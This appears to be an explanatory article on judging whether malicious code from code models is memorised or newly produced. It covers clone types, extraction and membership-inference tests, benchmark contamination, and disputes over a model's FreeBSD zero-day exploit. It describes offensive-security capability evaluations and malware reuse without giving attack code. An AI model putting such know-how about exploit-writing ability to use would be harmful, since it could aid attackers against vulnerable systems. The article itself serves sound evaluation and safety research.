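# Telling recall of known malware from new offensive work in code models

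## What recall and synthesis mean for malicious code

A code model is a large language model that writes or edits computer programs, alone or as an agent with tools. Its output is recall when it reproduces an example from its training data, either word for word or in its logic, and synthesis when it solves a problem whose solution was not in that data. The difference matters more for malicious code than for most programs, because AI developers decide how tightly to guard a model partly by what it can do in security tests, and repeating a twenty-year-old program takes much less ability than devising a new one.

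Suppose an evaluator asks a code model for a program that spreads itself from computer to computer, known as a worm. The model returns code that closely resembles a worm antivirus companies catalogued years ago. If the model copied that worm, the result may show only that it memorized the code. If it can write worms itself, it may also be able to write one that no antivirus company has seen.

Malicious code alone does not show whether a model recalled it or synthesised it. In *SoK*, Hartmann, Suri and colleagues (2023) review memorisation, in which a model stores particular training examples and can reproduce them. They observe that a correct answer does not show whether the model remembered it, reasoned its way to it, or made up something that happened to be right. They also concede that researchers have no clear boundary between memorisation and generalisation.

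Recall is harder to tell from new work in code than in prose, because two programmers who have never met will write similar code for the same job, using the same libraries and conventions. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Harmful Memorization in LLM Code Generation*, therefore warn that similarity alone may reflect ordinary reuse. Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, measured close matches in harmless code. A model trained on one set of Python functions completed 1.6% of them almost word for word, while an earlier version not yet trained on that set completed 1.2%. The earlier version may have been trained on near-identical code elsewhere, or the functions may have contained boilerplate that any decent model would predict from context; the figures do not separate the two. Either way, a close match is weak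 evidence that a model learned the code from the example it matches.

A poor match does not rule out copying either. Meeus and colleagues also found models that reproduced the logic of a training example in text so different that a word-level comparison missed it. An evaluator who has the original worm therefore needs more than that to tell whether a model copied it.

### Training data, malware and vulnerabilities

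In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a code model learns to predict each token (a word or a piece of one) in a document from the tokens before it. Hartmann and colleagues describe two later stages, in which the model trains on example prompts with suitable responses and then on ratings of its own answers. Much of the code in the training data comes from public repositories, where programmers share source code, and Meeus and colleagues note that model developers increasingly use users' coding sessions too. The training data can include anything people post publicly, including old malware.

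Analysts sort malware, which is software written to do harm, into families. Microsoft's *Malware naming* defines a family as a grouping by common characteristics, including attribution to the same authors, and gives each distinct version a variant letter, so that ".AF" follows ".AE". *Taming the mess of AV detection names* (2019), from the antivirus company G DATA, defines a family by descent, as all samples whose harmful part originates in the same or similar source code. The two definitions mostly produce the same groups, but they can differ when source code leaks and a stranger builds on it. G DATA admits that no clear line separates a new family from another variant of an old one. Analysts therefore already struggle to tell a copy from a new program when people wrote both, and they face the same difficulty with a worm from a code model.

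Many security tests involve a smaller task than writing complete malware. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do what the software should prevent, and an exploit is code or input that takes advantage of it. A CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, with a number such as CVE-2021-44228. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers don't yet know about. An N-day is public but not yet patched everywhere, so its description, its patch and sometimes a working exploit may all be in a model's training data. Evaluators also use capture-the-flag exercises (CTFs), in which solving the task reveals a secret string, the flag. Published solutions to these exercises can also enter the training data. The results of these tests help a developer judge whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the developer's safety policy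 requires stronger safeguards.

### From a copy to a new solution

Between copying a worm and inventing one lies a long stretch of intermediate cases. At the near end, the model returns the catalogued worm character for character. Only slightly further along is a copy with new variable names or rearranged statements. Researchers who study code clones, pieces of code that match in text, structure or behaviour, have a standard scale for this part of the range, which Meeus and colleagues summarise:

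- Type I clones are identical apart from spacing and comments.
- Type II clones also have different names for variables and functions.
- Type III clones have some changed statements.
- Type IV clones do the same thing in different syntax.

Type IV clones are hard to interpret because two programs that behave the same but share little text may have a common ancestor, or may have been written independently for the same purpose.

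The next step is adaptation to a new target. For example, the catalogued worm got in through a flaw in one program, and the model's version gets in through a flaw in another. Most of the text may still be old, in which case the result is a derivative, meaning that a person or a model built it from identifiable earlier code. But if nobody had published an attack on the second program, the model cannot have recalled that part whole. Recombination goes further, because the model takes components from two known malicious programs and writes the code that makes them work together. A new solution is furthest from recall, since neither its parts nor its plan trace back to any particular example.

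Synthesis requires that the solution to the problem was missing from the training data. An adapted or recombined program can meet that condition even if an expert would recognise every piece of it. How much such a program shows about the model's ability depends on what was missing. Changing one constant is trivial, but working out why the old method fails against the new target and fixing it may take skill.

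Zhang and colleagues tested adaptation directly, using ordinary programming exercises. They took 1,518 tasks from two public benchmarks, changed one element of the logic in each, and left the rest looking much the same. A model that only reproduced the familiar solution would fail the altered task with code close to the original answer. Across the Qwen-2.5 series, larger models generally lost less accuracy on the altered tasks, yet their answers were often as close to the original solution as those of smaller models, or closer. The improvement with size was clear on the easy tasks but inconsistent on the harder ones. Zhang and colleagues do not treat a failure to adapt as evidence that the original task was in the training data. Their experiment gives evaluators reason to doubt that the more a model's code resembles old code, the less the model could do on its own.

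### New code, new targets and new techniques

Malicious code can be new in at least three ways. The code itself may be new, meaning that no earlier program contains it. The target may be a flaw or a piece of software that nobody had attacked before. The technique, which is the method an attacker uses to turn a flaw into control of a machine, may also be new. A worm rewritten from scratch to do what an old one did has new code but an old target and an old technique. An attack that uses a standard method against a flaw everyone had overlooked has a new target and an old technique, and its code may also be new.

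Anthropic drew this distinction for its own model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported that the model had found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. They concluded that its exploitation techniques were well understood, but that the specific vulnerabilities and the ways it chained them were new. Chaining means using several vulnerabilities together, because one alone often gives an attacker too little. On the range from copy to new solution, this is recombination applied to new targets. Carlini and colleagues found little reassurance in the age of the techniques, since most people who find and exploit vulnerabilities do not invent new techniques either.

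In the first half of that remark, a company concedes a point about its own product. In the second half, it takes much of the concession back, so that half needs support from elsewhere. *Zero Day Attacks* (Jibunoh, Khanchi and Makanju, 2026) provides some. The paper gathers 937 records of zero-day vulnerabilities from two decades and, for 42 recent incidents, judges where the novelty lay. It found that the vulnerability was new, but the attackers mostly used it in familiar ways. Its main example is Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging library that let outsiders run their own code on affected systems. Attackers had long pursued that goal, but the flaw had been in the library for more than eight years without public disclosure.

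Jibunoh and colleagues collected incidents that involved undisclosed vulnerabilities, so they were bound to find that the vulnerabilities were new. Their selection did not guarantee that the techniques would be mostly old, which is the finding that matters for code models. Most human attackers would fail an evaluation that accepts only new techniques as a sign of ability.

Whether models will also produce new techniques is a separate question. Davis (2026), in *CHERI memory safety mitigates LLM-discovered vulnerability in FreeBSD*, considered it indisputable that new bugs were being found and exploits followed quickly, but unclear whether even the classes of vulnerability were changing.

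### Taking recall for ability

An evaluator can mistake a remembered answer for a skill. The clearest large-scale example comes from ordinary software engineering. In the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, a model must fix 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. The industry treated the benchmark as a standard measure of progress. It also mattered for safety because OpenAI tracks and forecasts this kind of ability under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities.

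OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that, for some of the tasks, every frontier model the company tested could reproduce either the original human-written fix or exact details of the problem statement. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests demanded a parameter that the task description did not explicitly require, and the model's written reasoning mentioned both the parameter and the software version that introduced it. OpenAI concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark in training. The scores were not worthless, since a model that can recite some of the fixes has not necessarily recited most of them, but they could no longer be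 taken as a measure of ability.

Security tests that use known flaws are open to the same doubt. Carlini and colleagues disclose in a footnote that when Anthropic's researchers asked Mythos Preview to exploit a set of known Linux vulnerabilities, the model in a few cases referred to already published exploitation walkthroughs. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026) reports that, based on the dates of software updates, the model may have seen the fix in training for 27 of 248 findings.

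This error may lead a developer to declare that a model has reached a threshold when it is only reproducing answers from its training data. The safeguards that follow then burden people who meant no harm. When Anthropic announced plans to block its models' most dangerous security outputs, it also announced an application scheme for security professionals whose legitimate work the blocks would hinder. Inflated scores also do slower damage, because they hide how much capability the next model adds.

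### Dismissing ability as recall

The opposite error is to dismiss a real skill as memory. One of Anthropic's showcase results for Mythos Preview was finding and exploiting a 17-year-old vulnerability in FreeBSD, an open-source operating system. flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick* (2026), a post on a critic's blog, called the discovery "just retrieval". According to the post, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) repaired its copy of older code that FreeBSD also built on in 2007, FreeBSD imported the unrepaired code a year later, and the model's training data contained MIT's repair.

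The post is right that MIT (2007) published an advisory about a flaw of the same kind in the same authentication component of its own software, so a close relative of the FreeBSD flaw had been public for almost two decades. But its conclusion claims too much, because it shows only that the old repair was available, not that the model used it. Even if the model did use it, the repair covered only MIT's software. Recognising the same mistake in FreeBSD, which reviewers had failed to do for 17 years, would be adaptation to a new target. flyingpenguin also reports that Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic replied that the showcase was the exploit, not the detection, and a patch from 2007 does not contain an exploit for FreeBSD.

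The post's better argument is against the idea that Mythos Preview had a rare ability. Eight small open-weight models (models that anyone can download) detected the same flaw when a security company tested them on it. An earlier Anthropic model also wrote a working exploit within days of the public advisory, though Carlini and colleagues say that it needed human guidance. This evidence does not show that Mythos Preview's ability came from memory. If many cheap models can find such flaws, defenders have more to worry about.

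The FreeBSD case also weakens the argument by Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic that a model's discovery of a zero-day must be genuine because the zero-day cannot have appeared in the training data. Although the model could not have recalled the answer, it could still have recalled a strong hint, such as the fix for a sibling program.

An evaluator who dismisses a model's real ability may clear it for release without the safeguards that its developer's own policy requires, and the harm then falls on people who run vulnerable software and had no part in the decision. In April 2026, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found, so these people had little protection. A false alarm is usually easier to correct, because a developer can lift an unnecessary restriction but cannot take back a model that people have already downloaded.

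## Finding out what a model may have seen and memorised

As in the FreeBSD dispute, public availability alone proves little. A code model can have recalled the catalogued worm only if the training data included the worm's source code and the model retained enough to reproduce it. When a developer publishes its training data, an evaluator can search it for the worm, but still needs an experiment to find out whether the model retained it. Most developers of leading models keep their data secret, so an evaluator has to infer both from indirect evidence.

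### How much malware source code is public

Public repositories hold thousands of malicious programs in source form, although malware mostly spreads as compiled programs and its writers rarely publish the source code. *SourceFinder* (Rokon, Islam and colleagues, 2020) searched GitHub with 137 keywords, including types of malware and the names of well-known examples, and found about 97,000 repositories. Three computer scientists labelled a sample by hand, and the team used those labels to train a classifier to recognise malware from a repository's title, description, topics, file names and README. The classifier identified 7,504 repositories as containing malware source code.

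In the hand-labelled sample, about one in nine of the repositories the classifier flagged was harmless (89% precision), and it found 86% of the malicious ones. The 86% covers only repositories that the keyword search had returned, so malware under an innocent name was not counted. The total has probably grown a good deal since, because the number of new malware repositories per year rose from 117 in 2010 to 2,166 in 2018.

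*MASCOT* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) presents a hand-checked collection of 6,032 malicious Windows programs from GitHub, dated November 2000 to February 2025. The team started with keywords from news reports and the names of known malware families, and read each repository's description to confirm that it was malicious and held real source code. They then looked through other repositories by the same malware authors and through forks, which are other users' copies of a repository. They split up repositories that bundled many programs, and added keywords as they went.

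Li and colleagues discarded forks with only trivial changes, such as renamed variables or different settings. Their collection is therefore a better count of distinct programs than of the copies that may be in a model's training data. It also overlaps with the 7,504 repositories because both teams searched GitHub, so adding the two totals would count some programs twice.

Family names are also often missing. Li and colleagues submitted 1,161 compiled C and C++ programs to VirusTotal, a service that runs files through many antivirus scanners, and obtained a family label for only 9.6% of them. An evaluator checking whether a model has seen a certain family therefore can't rely on finding that family's members by name.

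### Whether the code reached the training data

A few developers publish what they train on. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024), which describes an open code model and its dataset, mentions a tool that shows programmers whether their repositories are in it. In *OLMo-Detect* (2026), Shi, Xiang and colleagues indexed all the training data of the open model OLMo 2 and could look up any run of 13 tokens.

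An exact search can still miss near-duplicates. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) argues that these count as training data, because a model trained on a slightly reformatted copy has still been trained on the same content. Malware has many lightly edited forks, so an evaluator has to search for close relatives of the worm as well as the worm itself.

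Developers may also have filtered malware out of the training data. The StarCoder 2 team scanned its data with ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program, and removed 59,442 of 654 million files (0.009%). *Granite Code Models* (2024) describes the same kind of scan. But *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey, found no widely adopted standard for cleaning code training data, so one developer's practice is weak evidence of another's.

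A scan also doesn't guarantee that a particular program has been removed. Li and colleagues submitted programs to VirusTotal, and 9.9% of them raised no alarm even though the programs' documentation described them as malicious. VirusTotal checked those programs with many scanners, while the StarCoder 2 team used only one. Scanning code files also misses source code reproduced in articles or forum posts, which a general-purpose model may pick up from its web text.

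### Measuring what a model retained

Extraction is the standard test of memorisation. Researchers take a passage from the training data, give the model the beginning, and compare its continuation with the original. The beginning and the continuation are usually 50 tokens each, according to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026). Most studies of code make the model choose its most probable token at every step, so the same beginning always produces the same continuation. They count exact matches and often near matches.

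Al-Kaswan, Izadi and van Deursen (2024), in *Traces of Memorisation in Large Language Models for Code*, applied this test to Python. They took files with at least five copies on GitHub and cut out passages of 150 tokens. They kept 1,000 passages for which CodeGen-2B-Mono, given the first 100 tokens, could reproduce the last 50. Then they made the task harder by giving various models only the 50 tokens just before the ending. The smallest model in the CodeGen-Mono series, with 350 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training), completed 10% of the passages exactly. The largest, with 16 billion, completed 47%.

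The researchers had chosen widely copied passages that a sibling model could already reproduce, so the 47% does not show how much of all their training data the models memorise. It does show that larger models memorise more of such material. The largest model reproduced 69% of the passages that consisted mainly of data, such as lookup tables, and 44% of those that consisted of program logic.

In the main experiment of *Unveiling Memorization in Code Models* (2023), Yang, Zhao and colleagues had two versions of CodeParrot, a model for Python, generate 20,000 outputs each from an empty prompt. They then searched the outputs for stretches of at least six lines that exactly matched the training data. About 57% of the larger model's outputs and 43% of the smaller one's contained at least one such stretch. Much of the matching text was licence notices and import statements, the lines at the top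 of a file that load other code.

Yang and colleagues also found that the more often a memorised passage occurred in the training data, the more often the model produced it, with a rank correlation of 0.80 (1 would be perfect agreement). CodeParrot's developers had already removed exact duplicates of whole files, so the remaining repetition was in files that differed elsewhere.

In *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?*, Salerno, Al-Kaswan and Izadi (2025) examined how memorisation changes with fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a finished model further on a smaller, specialised dataset. They tested StarCoder2 on Java passages with more than three copies in its original training data. Given 250 tokens to start from, the largest version, with 15 billion parameters, completed 54.9% of the passages exactly. With 100 tokens, it completed 45.5%. After fine-tuning on 20,000 other Java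 files, the 250-token result fell to 23.5%. Released models usually go through several further stages of training, so they may reproduce less than their original versions. Meeus and colleagues list the effect of these later stages on memorised code as an open question.

The fine-tuning files themselves gave Salerno and colleagues a direct test of duplication, since they knew exactly how many copies of each passage the model had trained on. These are the shares that the largest model completed exactly, from 100 tokens:

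| Copies in the fine-tuning files | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% | 7.5% |
| 2 | 7.5% | 35.2% |
| 3 | 12.7% | 54.4% |
| More than 3 | 30.0% | 60.9% |

One extra copy made a large difference. But the model completed 30% of the most repeated passages even before fine-tuning on these files, although the compilers of the collection they came from had removed near-copies of StarCoder2's training data. Salerno and colleagues suggest that Java's repetitive structure may be part of the reason. Licence notices are probably another reason, because the same notice appears at the top of many otherwise different files. Without the "before" column, all 60.9% would have looked like memorisation of the fine-tuning files.

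The newest measurement on code, from June 2026, accounts for both selection and predictability. Meeus and colleagues drew functions at random from late-stage training data and kept those with meaningful logic. They counted a function as memorised only if the tested model reproduced it almost word for word and a reference model, as similar as possible but not trained on the late-stage data, did not. Between 0.3% and 1.0% of functions were memorised by this measure. The figure may be too low for some of the data, because part of it had also appeared in the reference model's earlier training.

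Model size and duplication still mattered under this stricter count. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model memorised up to 50% less than the 32-billion-parameter one. Python functions that the larger model reproduced closely had an average of 4.8 near-copies in the training data, compared with 0.2 for functions it reproduced in neither text nor behaviour.

### Why these rates do not carry over to malware

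None of these four teams set out to sample malicious code. Yang and colleagues warn that a model might memorise it, but their 14 categories of memorised content do not include it. Al-Kaswan and colleagues sorted their passages into program logic, tests, documentation, licences and data, as did Salerno and colleagues. Meeus and colleagues looked for logic that a company would want to protect. A few malicious files may have entered the samples by chance, but none of the teams counted them.

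Malware also differs from a random function in how often people copy it. Of the malware repositories that Rokon and colleagues found, 78% had fewer than two forks, while 2% had at least 100 and one had 1,393. If duplication works for malware as it does for other code, a rate of 0.3% to 1.0% is probably far too low for the source code of a famous worm and too high for a program that nobody copied. Removing duplicates from the training data only partly narrows this gap, because developers often compare whole files and so miss lightly edited copies. Filtering counteracts duplication, and if a developer removed every copy of the famous worm, the model would have nothing to recall.

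Average memorisation rates hide large differences between documents, even those that were certainly in the training data. Cooper and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, on whole books. By their measure, it had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* and almost none of another novel, *Killer Instinct*. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) makes the same point about earlier estimates that language models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences. Those estimates are averages for particular models, datasets and procedures. An evaluator therefore can't use them to determine whether a model has memorised a particular worm.

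### Knowledge cut-off dates

When the training data is secret, the easiest evidence to get is the model's knowledge cut-off, the date after which the data contains little or nothing. A model is unlikely to have memorised a program that first appeared after that date. If the program is older, the date shows only that the model could have seen it. Tests that compare a model's scores on older and newer problems depend on the same dates.

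Nobody appears to have published an error rate for the cut-off dates that developers state, but one well-documented source of error is that new documents contain old text. Cooper and colleagues used a recent novel as an example of writing that Llama 3.1 could not have seen, and had to remove passages that quote Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven". In their test on Wikipedia, OLMo 2 reproduced a 50-token passage from only one of 5,000 entries dated after its cut-off, and that passage matched older text.

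The problem is likely to be worse for malware, because its authors often build new variants on old code. Dates in a collection can also mislead. Li and colleagues date an original project by its earliest development, but a fork by its creation date. A 2025 fork of a 2010 program therefore looks new, and an evaluator who trusted the date would mistake recall of the old program for synthesis.

### Inferring membership from a model's probabilities

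Another approach, called membership inference, tries to tell from a model's behaviour whether a given file was in its training data. It relies on a model's tendency to give higher probabilities to text it has trained on. One method, Min-K%, averages the log probabilities of the least likely tokens in a file, on the theory that an unfamiliar file contains more tokens with very low probabilities. Another compares how improbable the whole file is under the model with its compressed size, to allow for repetitive text.

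Shi and colleagues tested 18 such methods on OLMo 2, whose training data they could check. They matched the files inside and outside the training data for vocabulary and, where possible, for quality and date. They scored each method by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random file from the training data above a random file from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. The best methods averaged 0.68 across all kinds of data. On code, the more effective methods averaged about 0.59 for Python and 0.64 for Java, so they would misrank about four in ten such pairs of Python files.

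The methods became unpredictable when the two groups of files were not matched, and the AUC shifted by up to 0.42, rising in some cases and falling in others. This is a serious obstacle for old malware, because the files an evaluator can be sure the model has not seen are mostly recent, and so differ from the old malware in age and style.

*Analyzing Code Provenance in LLMs for Programming Education* (Maity, Belbachir and colleagues, 2026) tested Min-K% on commercial models, using Python code from Stack Overflow. The AUC was 0.566 for GPT-5 and 0.654 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. At a threshold that would falsely flag 5% of unseen files, the method caught 10% of the supposed training files for GPT-5 and 6% for Gemini, compared with the 5% that guessing would have caught.

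Even these results probably overstate how well the methods detect training data. Maity and colleagues assumed that the models had trained on the Stack Overflow code, and made their "unseen" files by altering it, often by breaking its logic or converting it to another language. A model may give broken code a low probability whether or not it was trained on the original. The experiment was also small, with about 200 files in each group. Neither it nor the larger test on OLMo 2 gives evaluators a reliable way to tell whether a particular worm was in a secret dataset.

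Picking out the most likely copies among a model's own outputs is easier. Yang and colleagues ranked CodeParrot's outputs by four measures of the model's confidence. With outputs of 256 tokens, the top 100 were almost all memorised text under three of the measures. But more than half of all the larger model's outputs contained memorised text anyway, and for the smaller model, the top outputs under two of those three measures were all licence notices.

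Yang and colleagues also ranked outputs from InCoder and StarCoder, whose training data they could not fully check, and searched GitHub for the top 100 from each. They found matching code for 81% of the InCoder outputs and 75% of the StarCoder outputs, which makes memorisation plausible but does not prove it.

### Extraction as evidence about secret data

A long exact continuation is stronger evidence than a small difference in probabilities, if the model could not have guessed the text. Cooper and colleagues measured how often guessing succeeds by testing OLMo 2 on Wikipedia entries in its training data and comparable entries from after its cut-off. When the model had to supply only ten tokens, it succeeded for 7.5% of the training entries and about 1.8% of the later ones, so guessing could account for roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation. With 50 tokens the rates were 0.74% and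 0.04%, and the lower rate came from a single match, the old text mentioned above. These figures are for English prose, and the 30% that StarCoder2 completed before fine-tuning suggests that 50 tokens of code can be much easier to guess.

To set a threshold, Cooper and colleagues compare the suspected passage with *N* controls, similar passages that the model cannot have trained on. They compute how probable each passage is as a continuation of its own beginning, and then calculate

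$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of controls at least as probable as the suspected passage}}{N + 1}$$

If the suspected passage is more probable than all 99 controls, *p* is 0.01. Claiming memorisation only when *p* is 0.01 or less keeps the risk of a false claim about an unseen passage to 1%. With fewer than 99 controls, *p* cannot be as low as 0.01, even if the suspected passage is far more probable than every control.

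The guarantee holds only if the controls are comparable. Cooper and colleagues note that Arthur Conan Doyle will never write another Sherlock Holmes story, so a researcher who tests those stories has to use other mysteries as controls and make a weaker claim. The same problem arises with a twenty-year-old worm, because nobody can supply new worms by the same author from the same period. The calculation also requires the model's probabilities, which the provider of a closed model may not disclose.

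Failing to extract known malware from a model does not show that the model hasn't memorised it. Cooper and colleagues control the rate of false claims of memorisation, but their method doesn't estimate how much memorised text it misses. Much of what a model has memorised is also very unlikely to appear in its output. Llama 3.1 had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but passages covering only 12.3% of the book would be nearly certain to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts. A released model may also refuse to continue malicious code, but a refusal is not evidence of what it was trained on. Or it may reproduce only the program's logic, which Meeus and colleagues call functional memorisation.

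## Comparing a model's output with known code

An evaluator who has the catalogued worm's source code can compare it with the model's program line by line. This comparison is conclusive only if the model copied the text. Programmers also copy from one another, so researchers had methods for detecting disguised copies long before code models existed. Ruling out coincidence is harder and requires a reference model.

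### The four types of clone, by example

Roy and Cordy (2007) set out the four types of code clone that researchers still use in *A Survey on Software Clone Detection Research*. They were concerned with maintenance, because several studies had found that duplicates can make up 5% to 20% of a software system, and a programmer who finds a bug in one copy has to check all the others.

Take a harmless function that adds up the prices in a shopping basket:

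```python
def total(prices):
    result = 0
    for price in prices:
        result = result + price
    return result
```

Its clones could look like this:

- **Type I:** the same lines, with a comment above the loop and a blank line before the last one.
- **Type II:** the same lines, with `items` in place of `prices` and `s` in place of `result`.
- **Type III:** the same function, with an extra line that rounds the result to a whole number.
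- **Type IV:** the single line `return sum(prices)` in place of the loop, which leaves the adding to a function built into Python.

Types I to III are defined by shared text, so a Type III clone can behave differently from the original, as the rounding version does. Type IV clones share behaviour and can arise without copying, since most Python programmers would write `return sum(prices)` without having seen the loop.

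Researchers who study code clones may count two programs as clones even if neither was copied from the other. Zhu, Yoshida and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-Based Code Clone Detection*, drew some of their test pairs from CodeNet, a collection of programming competition entries. They counted two solutions to the same problem as clones, although nothing suggests that one contestant had copied the other. A clone detector that uses this definition may therefore match a model's worm to known malware that the model did not copy.

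### Five kinds of comparison

The simplest method compares text, either by requiring an exact match or by counting the edits needed to turn one text into the other. The widely used BLEU score measures how many runs of one to four tokens the two texts share. Text comparison finds Type I clones once spacing and comments are removed, but every renamed variable lowers the score, and `return sum(prices)` shares almost no text with the loop.

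A syntax tree shows how the parts of a program fit together, such as an addition inside a loop inside a function. If the comparison ignores variable names, Type II clones match completely and Type III clones mostly match. The one-line version has no loop, so its tree is quite different. According to *HyClone* (2025), methods that use text, tokens or syntax trees do well on exact and near-exact duplicates but have trouble with Type IV clones.

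Embeddings are meant to get past this limit. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model assigns to a piece of text or code, so that items with similar meanings get similar lists. The results depend heavily on the model used. *Identifying and Characterizing Semantic Clones of Solidity Functions* (2026) compares three such models on functions written in Solidity, a language for blockchain programs. The researchers had a chatbot summarise each function in words, and treated two functions as clones if the embeddings of their summaries had a similarity above 0.8.

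The most conservative of the three models identified 31% of the true clones and correctly rejected 84% of the other pairs. CodeBERT, which was trained on source code, identified 93% of the clones but rejected none of the other pairs. Embeddings of the code itself might have given different figures. Still, a similarity score of 0.8 between two programs means little to an evaluator who doesn't know which model produced it.

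The most direct test for Type IV clones, which do the same thing with different code, is to run both programs on the same inputs and compare what they do. Given the prices 2 and 3, a loop that adds them and a one-line sum both return 5. But two programs can agree on every input the evaluator tries and still differ on others, and most real code won't run without particular files, libraries or network services.

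Finally, an evaluator can ask a language model whether two programs are clones, meaning that they do the same thing. Zhu and colleagues tested five models with four prompts. They scored the answers by F1, which combines the share of clones a model finds with the share of pairs it labels as clones that really are. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.943 out of 1 on CodeNet. Scores were much lower on BigCloneBench, a collection of functions from open-source Java software, and most combinations of model and prompt did badly on clones that shared little text.

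Most of the models gave the same verdict all five times on more than 90% of the pairs. An evaluator therefore gains little by asking the same judge again, because it will usually repeat its mistakes. *HyClone* argues that differences in syntax make such judges miss Type IV clones. It tries to correct for this by running the code whenever the judge decides that two programs are not clones.

### What people copy when they write malware

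In *The MalSource Dataset* (2018), Calleja, Tapiador and Caballero searched real malware for cloned code. They collected the source code of 456 samples from 428 families, dating from 1975 to 2016. For the 115 projects with C or C++ code, they used plain text comparison and Deckard, a tool that compares syntax trees. They then grouped near-identical matches and checked the groups by hand.

| Method | Clones reported | Real | False | Running time |
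|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deckard | 7,655 | 984 | 6,671 (87%) | 1.4 hours |
| Text as written | 1,040 | 973 | 67 (6.4%) | 198 hours |
| Text without spacing or capitals | 959 | 904 | 55 (5.7%) | 209 hours |

Deckard made so many errors because it ignores names, data types and fixed values. It matched two lists whose numbers differed in both type and value. It also matched an instruction to copy a file with one to add an entry to a table, because both consisted of a function name followed by three arguments.

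Text comparison made few such errors, but it can't match a passage once someone has renamed the variables. The totals were similar, at 984 and 973, but Deckard's clones averaged 112 lines and those from the raw text comparison averaged 26, partly because the text method broke long clones into several short ones and counted each piece.

Calleja and colleagues suspect that more sophisticated tools would not have found many more clones. They think malware authors mostly paste in working components without changing them. That is plausible for components that are hard to write and easy to break. But neither of their methods could have found a thorough rewrite, so their data can't show how rare rewrites are.

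The reused material was of four kinds:

- **Supporting code** handles file formats, network protocols and the internals of the operating system. Three Windows programs from 2004, 2013 and 2014 shared 3,054 lines of such definitions.
- **Malicious functions** infect a machine, spread to others or act on the victim. The MyDoom worm and a later botnet called HellBot shared 2,546 lines that ran a mail relay and a fake domain-name server.
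- **Plain data** includes lists of common passwords and internet addresses.
- **Code that hinders analysis** disguises the program or interferes with antivirus software.

The paper gives inconsistent figures for the share of each kind, but supporting code and malicious functions together made up about four-fifths of the clones the team classified.

The longest clone, at 22,709 lines, was of the last kind and appeared in both the Cairuh worm and the Hexbot botnet. It involved hardly any programming, because it was a list of numbers that held a copy of a ready-made packing tool, a program that disguises other programs. A code model that reproduced the whole clone would show extraordinary recall but almost no programming skill, so the length of a match is a poor guide to what a model can do.

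Some of the shared code was not malicious. When Calleja and colleagues compared their samples with ten well-known open-source projects, they found up to 210 relevant clones in four of them. All the matches with the Linux kernel, the gcc compiler and the ClamAV antivirus program came from zlib, a common compression library. A model's program could also match known malware because both include the same harmless library.

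Li and colleagues found that reuse was still common in their newer collection of Windows malware. Programmers had copied single functions from viruses and worms written around 2000 into keyloggers, backdoors and other types of program, sometimes without renaming them. But Li and colleagues also relied on Deckard, and they concede that its false positives can interfere with the results. The evidence is more convincing where the function names match as well as the structure.

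### When a model changes the text and keeps the behaviour

Code models often change the text of a component they reproduce, whereas people who paste one in usually leave it intact. Pianese, Orbinato and colleagues (2026) compared model-written scripts with real malicious scripts in *AI-Generated PowerShell Malware* and found that the text often differed while the behaviour overlapped. For the best model, the median overlap in behaviour was 84.5%, and 48.4% of its scripts overlapped completely with the real ones. But the models had been given a description of what each script should do, and there was no reference model, so the overlap may show only that the models followed the description.

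Meeus and colleagues designed their experiment to separate memory from this kind of competence. They took a function *x* from a model's training data and gave the model only the function's opening line, which states its name and inputs, and up to 250 tokens of the code before it. The model had to write the rest without a description of the task. A reference model, which had not trained on the data in question, received the same prompt. With $x_T$ for the tested model's version and $x_R$ for the reference model's, *x* counts as functionally memorised if it meets three conditions:

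1. $\text{SIM}_{\text{func}}(x, x_T) \ge 0.8$, so the tested model's version behaves like the original.
2. $\text{SIM}_{\text{text}}(x, x_T) < 0.75$, so its text is too different for a text comparison to flag. The measure here is BLEU.
3. $\text{SIM}_{\text{func}}(x, x_R) < 0.8$, so the reference model's version does not behave like the original.

The third condition makes the measure counterfactual, because it depends on what a model would have written without the training example. If the function calculated a shopping-basket total, models trained with and without the example would both write code that adds up the prices, so the match would not count. The second condition only separates functional memorisation from near-verbatim copying, which Meeus and colleagues counted separately.

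The similarity in behaviour is the share of test inputs on which two functions do the same thing:

$$\text{SIM}_{\text{func}}(x, x^{*}) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[\text{Exec}(x, I_k) = \text{Exec}(x^{*}, I_k)\right]$$

Here $x^{*}$ is a model's version of the function, and $I_k$ is the *k*-th input, including any files or settings that the function reads. $\text{Exec}$ is a record of everything observable when the function runs, such as the value it returns, the errors it raises and the files it writes. The bracket is 1 if the two records match exactly and 0 otherwise.

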